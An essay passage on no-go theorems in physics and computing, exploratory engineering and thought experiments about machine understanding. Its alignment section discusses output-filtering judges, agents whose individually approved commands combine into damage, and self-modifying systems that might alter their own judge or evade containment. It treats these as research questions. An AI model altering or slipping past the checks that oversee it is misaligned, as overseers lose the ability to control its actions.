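Bell also noticed that in Bohm's theory the motion of one particle can depend immediately on what a magnet does to another particle far away. He asked whether every hidden-variable theory must have this feature, and by the time his paper appeared, he had already published a proof that any such theory must have it if its predictions agree with quantum mechanics. Physicists have since tested the relevant predictions many times, and the results have agreed with quantum mechanics. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes the many no-go theorems that followed. The assumption that distant events do not influence each other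 immediately is harder to give up than von Neumann's rule about averages because, unlike that rule, it has support from the rest of physics.

### Programs that check programs

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that someone had such a program, *H*. A programmer could then write another program, *D*, that works as follows:

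1. *D* reads the text of some program *p*.
2. It uses *H* to find out whether *p* would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is that *p* would stop, *D* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is that *p* would run for ever, *D* stops.

When *D* is given its own text as input, it runs for ever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run for ever. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists. Mathematicians call a question *undecidable* if no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

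Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "fire". For any program *p* and input *x*, someone could write a new program that runs *p* on *x* without showing the output and then prints "fire". The new program prints the word only if *p* stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

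Both are *worst-case results*. Every proposed method fails on at least one program, but it may work on the program that someone cares about. A program that only prints "hello" clearly stops. It is much harder to judge a program that tests the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, because it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Programmers can also write software with a proof in mind. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof relied on bridging premises, such as that the hardware works correctly.

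Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have limited memory. A computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Whether it will ever stop is therefore decidable in principle for every real computer. But 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking them all is *intractable*, meaning that it is possible in principle, but the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that they soon exceed what is available.

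### Is alignment undecidable?

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what people intended it to do. Several writers have argued from Turing's theorem that nobody can guarantee this. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Turing's theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and concludes that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Turing's theorem does not support so strong a conclusion by itself. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program can be powerful and still predictable in the respect that matters. For example, the designers of a chess program can prove that it never makes an illegal move, even if they cannot foresee which moves it will play.

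In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that the general question is undecidable. They imagine a judge, a program that takes a system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But they stress that this result is about arbitrary systems, and argue that engineers should build only systems that come with a guarantee.

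They describe several ways to do this. An engineer can start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. A neural network of fixed size always finishes computing, so if its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impractical because even a 38-character message, at 8 bits per character, has about 3 × 10⁹¹ possible values. It takes less computation to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. The combined system then never gives an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the network.

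The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that writing a judge is the main difficulty. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they also discuss agents, which run a language model repeatedly and act on its outputs. An agent may run forever even if its language model always finishes, so they suggest a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. But a judge that examines one output at a time can still approve a series of individually harmless commands that together do damage. A guarantee for an agent would need a judge that examines whole sequences of actions, which is harder to write.

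Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that restricting AI to finite machines does not solve the problem. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in practice. He then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every condition expressible in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify an AI system as safe across all possible hardware. But this too is a worst-case result. A designer needs a proof for only one safety condition, and mathematicians often prove that a particular condition holds in finite structures of every size.

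His more interesting argument concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, he proves that no procedure can tell in every case whether the next rewrite will change a program from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. He concludes that a system can be permanently certified as safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

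A designer can avoid this result with a rule that lets the system rewrite everything except the judge and the part that blocks rejected outputs. The system's behaviour can then keep changing, but every output still has to pass the judge. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a loss of generality, because he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by open-ended self-modification. AGI more commonly means an AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, and he does not show that such a system must be free to rewrite its own judge. The designer would still need evidence that the system cannot alter the judge by some other route, such as a hardware fault.

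Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem in 2021 to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people or whether anyone could contain it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has such a trait. One possible reason is that whether a machine is contained may depend on its network connections as well as on what it computes.

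None of these replies makes today's language models verifiable. Companies train them on data rather than assembling them from parts with proven properties, and nobody has written a judge that recognises every harmful output. These are practical obstacles, and better methods could reduce them without contradicting Turing or Rice.

### Which assumptions does a builder have to accept?

Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that physicists have often drawn conclusions that such theorems do not support. His main example comes from particle physics. Some symmetries concern space and time. For instance, the laws of physics are the same in every place. Others are internal, such as the near-equivalence of protons and neutrons under the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists hoped to unite the two kinds. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five stated conditions,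 the two could coexist but not be united, and most physicists then gave up the attempt.

Between 1971 and 1974 three groups united them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Besides its five conditions, the theorem depended on the assumption that a certain kind of algebra describes all symmetries. The three groups unknowingly used a more general kind, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s. Experiments have not found the particles that supersymmetry predicts, so the theory may still be false, but the theorem had not ruled it out. Bell found a similar unstated assumption in a later proof against hidden variables, and wrote that the danger was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

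A reader who checks only a theorem's listed assumptions can miss the one that fails. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) therefore recommends examining the theorem's theoretical framework as well. It also helps a builder to ask whether the aim can be achieved without satisfying every assumption. Biologists wanted finer images of cells and did not need all the molecules to glow at once, so they could drop Abbe's assumption. Similarly, a theory of hidden variables has to give the right averages, but the values for each particle need not add up.

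Carnot's limit has held because no heat engine can escape the second law of thermodynamics, and the evidence for that law comes from far more than engines. Turing's theorem covers every program by definition. Extending it to every step-by-step procedure requires the further premise that a program can carry out any such procedure. Most mathematicians accept this premise because all the serious attempts to define a procedure have turned out to be equivalent.

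Even when a limit holds, people may be able to get what they need another way. They can get work from fuel without a heat engine, or prove that the particular program they intend to run is correct. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) similarly argues that some no-go theorems, including Bell's, lose their force when the question is which physical systems people can build to reproduce the statistics of quantum mechanics. For example, two ordinary computers can reproduce these statistics if they exchange messages, because Bell's theorem applies only when neither side can influence the other.

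In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty claimed limits, which vary greatly in strength. They sort these by mechanism into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Rice's theorem belongs to the first group, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions is a trade-off. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries as unproven, and acknowledge that some results are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. They describe the result that people cannot control AI as holding under "degenerate conditions". The claim that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions depends, in their table, on treating an explanation as a proof, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault can often use a much less complete explanation.

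Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This follows from Rice's theorem for a method that must work on every possible system. But engineers can sometimes prove that a particular system's software meets its specification, as they did with seL4. They then need evidence that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and that the specification describes what people actually want.

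## What is speculation worth before anything can be tested?

Goddard calculated how a rocket could reach the Moon seven years before he launched a liquid-fuel rocket, and Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Neither could test his idea at the time, but somebody had to take such ideas seriously before anyone could know which experiments to try.

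The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a rule of this in the late 1890s: "Do not block the way of inquiry." He listed four ways people break it: claiming absolute certainty, saying that nobody will ever know some particular thing, saying that some fact has no explanation, and supposing that a law has reached its final form. His example of the second was Comte's claim that nobody would ever know the composition of the stars.

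In a 1950 paper on thinking machines, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would answer typed questions so much like a person that, after five minutes, the average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for this conjecture, and spent much of the paper replying to objections. But he wrote that "conjectures are of great importance since they suggest useful lines of research," and he thought they could do no harm as long as people kept them separate from proved facts. He also rejected the popular idea that scientists move only from one established fact to the next.

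### Explaining how something is possible

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who learned to program in the early 1970s, defended such conjectures more fully in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978). He objected to the usual description of science as a search for laws. A law sets a limit on what can happen, and nobody can look for limits before knowing some of the possibilities. Considering a possibility in turn requires concepts to describe it. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, but Sloman thought inventing the concepts of pressure and volume was a deeper achievement than discovering the law.

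He therefore put three scientific tasks ahead of the search for laws: devising concepts and notations, finding out what kinds of things can really exist or happen, and explaining how those things are possible. Analysing words is not enough to find out what can exist or happen, because a person can describe a lump of wood turning into gold, or an element with atomic number 325, without learning whether either is possible. A single instance proves that something is possible, and no later discovery undoes that result, whereas scientists keep having to revise their laws.

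Sloman thought that without an actual example, people can only infer tentatively that something is possible. They can do so if they have a consistent description of it, in terms that already work for actual things, and if no well-established law rules it out. He conceded that this inference can be wrong, because the established laws may contain errors and omissions.

An explanation of a possibility, in his sense, is a theory from which someone can derive that possibility. The theory of natural selection, for example, explains how undirected mutations can lead to changes that look purposeful, although biologists cannot use it to predict most of those changes. Similarly, a computer program explains how the behaviour it produces is possible. If a theory only explains possibilities, no observation can refute it, because "X is possible" does not imply that X will ever happen. For example, Newton's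 mechanics allows a very large body to pass near the Earth and pull it out of its orbit, and the fact that this has never happened is not evidence against his theory.

Sloman held that people can still judge such explanations rationally, and gave ten criteria:

1. Someone can derive the possibility from the theory by valid steps, which may involve diagrams or a running program as well as sentences.
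2. The theory is definite, so that people can tell what it explains and what it does not.
3. It is general, and preferably covers some possibilities that nobody knew about before, but it does not explain too much.
4. It accounts for details as well as the bare possibility.
5. It is not circular.
6. Its derivations are explicit enough for other people to check.
7. It is plausible, in that it contradicts no known facts.
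8. It is economical, with no assumptions that do no work.
9. It has heuristic power, meaning that it helps people find its gaps and errors and solve problems with it.
10. Other people can extend it into a theory that explains more.

A theory that explains thinking by supposing a soul that already thinks fails the fifth test. A computer model of thinking passes, because assuming that computers are possible is very different from assuming that minds are. Sloman thought nearly all psychological theories failed the first test, because the behaviour followed from them only "in the mind of a sympathetic audience" that filled in the missing steps. A person who writes such a theory as a program has to supply those steps.

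Most of these criteria can help people choose between theories before anyone does an experiment. Sloman admitted that the last is an exception, because the only way to learn whether a theory can be extended is to try extending it. A theory could also satisfy the first nine and still be wrong about the world.

### Conjectures that can fail

Karl Popper, the philosopher who influenced Sloman most on these questions, wanted a stricter test. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he allowed a conjecture to come from anywhere, even a dream, but counted it as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim that all ravens are black passes this test because one white raven would refute it, but the claim that a white raven exists, with no place or time given, fails because nobody can search every place at every time.

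Popper pointed out that laws of nature work as prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to the claim that no perpetual motion machine exists, so a single working one would refute it. By the same standard, "no machine can hold a conversation" is a scientific claim, unlike "some machine could hold a conversation." But someone has to build such a machine to refute the first claim, and people who try usually do so because they believe the second.

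People can make an existence claim testable by adding details. Popper accepted that such a claim may make a larger theory easier to test. For example, chemists in the early 1920s had not yet identified element 72. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that it would resemble zirconium, so Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy searched zirconium ores, found the element and named it hafnium. If the ores had contained none, that would have been evidence against Bohr's theory. Turing's prediction could fail in a similar way because it included a date and a percentage.

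Popper also granted that people can discuss untestable ideas rationally, and that such ideas can inspire science. Philosophers speculated about atoms for more than two thousand years before anyone could test for them. Sloman acknowledged these concessions and concluded that the remaining dispute over what to call "science" was a "trivial semantic point". He still thought that Popper's boundary between science and non-science had bad effects, because students learned from it to look for what always happens and neglect what has happened only once. For example, only Beethoven wrote his compositions, but the fact that a human being could write them also needs an explanation.

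Popper's rule protects better against self-deception, because it makes people say in advance what would prove them wrong. Sloman's third criterion offers a weaker protection. He wrote that a theory loses credit, though it is not disproved, if people look repeatedly for something it allows and never find it. He did not say how much credit it loses or how many failed attempts this takes.

### Build it and see

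Dennett's 1988 paper is about what to do when people disagree over whether a machine could work. Dennett describes a 1978 debate at Tufts University in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Roger Schank's programs for understanding language. They began by condemning the work on first principles, but by the end Chomsky had conceded that people might after all understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift mechanisms. He thought this would be a shame, because psychology would then not be interesting. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, replied from the audience that psychology might turn out to be like engineering.

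Dennett agreed with Minsky that the mind may be a collection of shortcuts and patches with no deep law behind it, because natural selection builds on whatever is already there. If so, reasoning from general principles will reveal little about the mind, and investigators will have to take the mechanism apart or try to build one like it.

Dennett compared AI projects to thought experiments, because most of them explore how something might be done. But an AI researcher has to make the idea run on a computer, while a philosopher can leave the background assumptions vague. Philosophers are hardly ever surprised by their thought experiments, whereas programs constantly disappoint the people who write them. AI researchers also start from intuitions and more or less a priori arguments about which features a system must have, but they "leave themselves some room to be surprised by the results". Dennett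 expected sceptics to be right about most projects, and he thought it an advantage that the failure of the system itself would show this.

Dennett wrote that nobody can tell whether speculative AI proposals are hopeless without building and testing them, but then conceded an exception. If an a priori refutation is sound, a builder who ignores it will eventually face "a chorus shouting 'We told you so!'" One example is Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever. This still leaves the problem of recognising a sound refutation. When that is in doubt, Dennett wrote, the answer in AI is "Build it and see," while philosophers respond with more analysis.

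Dennett thought philosophers often treated AI researchers like the amateurs who keep trying to square the circle with compass and straightedge, which mathematicians have proved impossible. But the supposed proofs against AI depended on idealisations and on assumptions about which conditions were plausible, and Dennett likened them to the notorious proofs that bumblebees cannot fly. They lacked a well-supported bridging premise, and one way to test such a premise is to build the system.

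### The dispute over molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He called them assemblers, and expected them to make almost anything, including more assemblers. Nobody could build one, so he used a method he calls exploratory engineering. The engineer applies known physical laws to a machine that present tools cannot build, and leaves such wide margins for error that rough calculations are enough. The aim is to find a lower bound on what later engineers could achieve, without predicting what they will build. This is close to Sloman's rule for inferring that an unrealised thing is possible. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler compared his studies to the work on spaceflight before Sputnik.

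One of Drexler's arguments concerns speed. A part moving at speed *v* over a distance *L* can repeat its motion about *v* ÷ *L* times a second. A part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, can work a million times as often. He inferred that a factory with such parts would produce a million times as much for its mass.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, rejected the whole idea in 2001. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* asks how soon people will see such robots, and answers "never". From the excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, his argument runs as follows:

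1. The bond between two atoms depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby.
2. So a machine that puts an atom in place has to control every atom in the region, which is about a nanometre across.
3. It needs a separate finger for each of those atoms.
4. The fingers consist of atoms themselves, so they are too fat to fit.
5. They are also sticky, so they will often fail to let go of an atom in the right spot.
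6. So no such machine is possible.

Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers of this kind. His machines would bring whole molecules together, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, join molecules without gripping each atom separately. If Drexler is right, Smalley's third premise is false, and his conclusion applies only to a machine with such fingers, which nobody had proposed.

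In his answer, Smalley left aside his argument about fingers and argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine using them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. The claim about water was too strong, because Alexander Klibanov and his colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. Drexler replied that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, he said, the engineer could change the conditions or choose a different product.

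Smalley's best point, made in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the desired one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. This objection concerns feasibility, and experiments can test it. He then treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which does not follow.

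Three years later, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It mentioned technical arguments that such factories could work, but pointed out that the factories would have to make very few errors, run very fast and use energy with almost perfect efficiency. According to *molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post that reprints part of the report, the committee observed that the necessary tools did not yet exist and that people could only model them on computers. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the committee found reliability very difficult to predict and recommended experiments. It did not side with Drexler or Smalley.

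Chemists at a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, have since placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Tall molecules stand on one silicon surface, each with a carbon pair at the top under a protective iodine atom. A flat silicon chip covered with hydrogen hangs above them. The chemists remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, strip the iodine from one molecule, and line the molecule up with the site. They then switch off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When the surfaces separate again, the carbon pair should stay on the chip.

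This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and extended pairs into chains of four carbon atoms. Calculations could not have predicted this success with any confidence. They put the strength of the bond between the carbon and the tool at 5.20 electronvolts and the new bond to the chip at 5.14, so it was unclear which would break, but in practice the bond to the tool nearly always did.

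On bare silicon, the same tool was much less reliable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Smalley had warned of unwanted reactions like this, but the team found a use for this one. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Drexler had recommended this approach in 2003, when he suggested changing the conditions or the product.

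The company reported these results in preprints, and the researchers identify the products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. If they are right, chemists can carry out at least a few precise reactions by mechanical positioning, without fingers, enzymes or liquid. That would contradict Smalley's claim that every such system needs a liquid. The list of reactions is still very short, and each molecule delivers only one carbon pair before the operators need a new one.

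An assembler would also have to be far more reliable. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. With 184 successes in 197 attempts, *p* ≈ 0.934, so the chance is about 50% for ten steps and 0.1% for a hundred. A sequence of a million steps would need an error rate below one in a million to succeed half the time. Error correction could relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have begun to correct errors by picking up stray silicon atoms. Nobody has built anything like the factory Drexler described, so his larger claim remains untested.

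### What speculation costs

Turing overlooks the work that people put into conjectures when he says that they do no harm. In an example Dennett discusses, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined programming into a machine everything that an intelligent person knows, and predicted that this would take generations and produce something "dreadfully unimaginative". Douglas Lenat was already attempting it in a project called Cyc, whose staff wrote out common knowledge by hand, such as that people prefer not to have their feet cut off. Most leading AI researchers shared Putnam's doubts. Dennett noted that the project had its funding and that its results remained to be seen.

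In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By his death in 2023, it had taken some 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of entries, according to common estimates. It found some commercial uses but never reached the point at which it could learn most things for itself by reading. Language models later picked up much everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out. Yet this record doesn't refute the idea behind Cyc, because a supporter can always say that it needed more rules. Lenat's original estimate was therefore useful, because it gave his backers a point at which to ask whether to continue.

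Dreyfus's alchemist boasted that nobody had proved his search hopeless, but he never said how much failure would count against it. No number of failed attempts can refute the claim that a machine is possible when the claim specifies no design, date or budget. Such a claim may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for the next attempt.

Speculation can also alarm people before there is anything to fear. In the letters Baum published, Smalley described reading thirty school essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the students assumed self-copying robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler answered this kind of complaint by arguing that false claims of impossibility are dangerous too, because they discourage people from preparing for a technology that somebody may eventually build.

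Peirce opposed blocking inquiry, but he also wrote about the economy of research. He advised giving priority to hypotheses that are cheap to test, even unlikely ones, because they can be ruled out quickly if they fail. Some claims in Drexler's proposal are much cheaper to test than others. A small team can find out whether a molecule will leave two carbon atoms at a chosen spot on a silicon chip. If it never does, nobody needs to design the factory he proposed.

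## Can a thought experiment show what a machine will never do or understand?

In a thought experiment, someone describes an imaginary case, works out what would be true in it and draws a general conclusion. Writers have used thought experiments to argue that machines will never do certain things, and that a machine that did them would still understand nothing. People can test a claim that no machine will do something by trying to build one that does it, but it is less clear what would count as a test of whether a machine understands.

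### Things no machine would do

When Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, predicted that no machine would reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, he was proposing a way to tell machines from people. He added another test, which was whether the thing could act sensibly in every situation, and he gave a reason why machines would fail it:

1. Reason is a universal instrument, which people can use on any occasion.
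2. A machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action.
3. No machine could contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life.
4. So every machine will fail somewhere that a person would succeed by using reason.

Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements of parts to act in every situation as reason lets people act. At the time, "morally impossible" meant too unlikely to take seriously. He denied that such a machine was feasible, but didn't claim that the idea was contradictory. He was also unimpressed that machines beat people at single tasks. A clock keeps time better than any person, but he attributed this only to how its wheels were arranged.

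He was right that no machine could store a separate response for everything. Even a list of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. But a child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can add any two numbers, and a machine can follow the same rule. His second premise is mistaken. Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that one digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, using a new program for each task without needing new parts.

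Dennett suggests that Descartes was thinking of the clockwork figures of his day. Descartes could see that neither a thousand gears nor ten thousand would ever hold a conversation. He would not have found the idea of a million tiny gears turning millions of times a second contradictory, but he had no way to take it seriously.

Ada Lovelace made a more cautious claim in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, but did not show that it lacked the capacity. The engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can learn for itself, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could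 have imitated it.

A stronger version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, because he seldom fully worked out what to expect. He traced the objection to the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But somebody can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best opening move. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved with practice until it played better than he did.

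Language models fit Lovelace's description even less well. Engineers know how to order a computer to train one, but nobody could write out the finished model's behaviour as a set of instructions. Turing already wanted "machine" to include devices whose builders could not explain how they worked, because the builders had used a largely experimental method.

Turing listed many other things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines had to be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

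The machines people had seen were a poor sample because nearly all had very little memory. Until shortly before Turing wrote, a store of a thousand digits was very rare. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, which gave it 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Turing thought that people who complained that machines lack variety were complaining about their lack of storage.

Another item on the list was making mistakes. Turing granted that an abstract machine cannot malfunction, by definition. But a machine that generalises from evidence will sometimes reach a false conclusion, even when every part works as designed.

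Turing suspected that many of these claims were not really about behaviour, because if someone explained how a machine could do the thing in question, the critic would object that the method was only mechanical. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing imagined asking a machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and the machine replying that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He thought that Jefferson would drop his objection if the machine could keep this up. Otherwise Jefferson would have to hold that the only way to know whether something thinks is to be that thing, which would leave him unsure whether other people think.

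### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle rejected Turing's test but did not doubt that other people think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions whether he did.

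Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He recognizes the characters only by their shapes and uses the rules to choose which ones to pass out in response to those that come in. The people outside regard these as questions and answers, and they can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that the computer wouldn't understand anything either.

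Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. A computer program is purely formal, or *syntactic*. Its rules apply to symbols without reference to what they mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

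The room is supposed to make the third premise obvious. Searle's target was what he called strong AI, the view that anything running the right program must have a mind, because thinking is just manipulating formal symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a wider target, functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by the material that fills those roles.

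Searle thought that machines can think, because he counted the brain as a machine. He left open whether people could build a thinking machine from silicon. But he thought such a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that a program could not supply these, just as a simulated stomach could not digest a pizza. Dennett complained that Searle never specified what these powers were.

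Critics at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese.

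The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed with Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he distinguished the man from the process running in his head. He agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese but thought the process might, if it met certain other conditions. Similarly, a computer can simulate a second computer that opens files the first can't open by itself. So we can't conclude that the process doesn't understand Chinese just because it runs inside a man who doesn't.

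Searle also answered that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. He accused his critics of insisting, without argument, that the system must understand because its answers are right. This is a fair complaint if good answers are their only evidence. But his description of the Chinese part assumes the disputed point, that a process following formal rules contains nothing more than squiggles.

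According to the robot reply, symbols would acquire meaning if they had the right causal connections to the world. Engineers could put the computer inside a robot, with cameras for input and motors for output. Searle replied that he could do the computer's job inside the robot too. Some of the characters passed to him would come from the cameras, and some that he passed out would move the robot's legs, but he would know nothing of this and would still not understand Chinese. Supporters can accept all of that and still think the robot would understand. Their position therefore also depends on whether a system can understand something that a person inside it does not.

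Searle thought the argument applied equally to neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in the network. None of them would understand Chinese, however well they answered questions in it together.

Searle grants that the answers from the Chinese Room are perfect, so no performance by a machine could refute him, whether it translated a novel or passed a medical exam. A machine's failures would not support him either. Because the thought experiment is compatible with every possible result, it provides no evidence about whether computers will replace interpreters.

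### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that does predict failures. They were objecting to claims that language models such as GPT-2 understood text. They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. These intentions are about something outside language. Bender and Koller write meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention it can convey. On their definition, to understand *e* is to recover *i* from it.

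In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies with the sort of praise that B used to send. A may be satisfied, because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus's answer would now reveal that it isn't B.

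The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Meaning relates language to something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning.
5. People keep saying new things about a changing world, and good replies depend on meaning.
6. So a sensitive enough test will expose the system.

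Searle would accept the fourth step but does not need the last. Bender and Koller say explicitly that their system would fail the test, regardless of what passing it might have shown.

Bender and Koller tested the version of GPT-2 with 774 million adjustable settings, or *parameters*. They had it continue a story about a man with some sticks who was being chased by a bear. Its continuations included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and placing the sticks over his head. GPT-2 continued the words "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction.

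The prediction about arithmetic was already false when their paper appeared in July 2020. In May, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model also trained to predict text. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it answered every two-digit addition correctly and about 80% of three-digit ones. The team searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. But it had not fully learned the rule for carrying, since it got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right.

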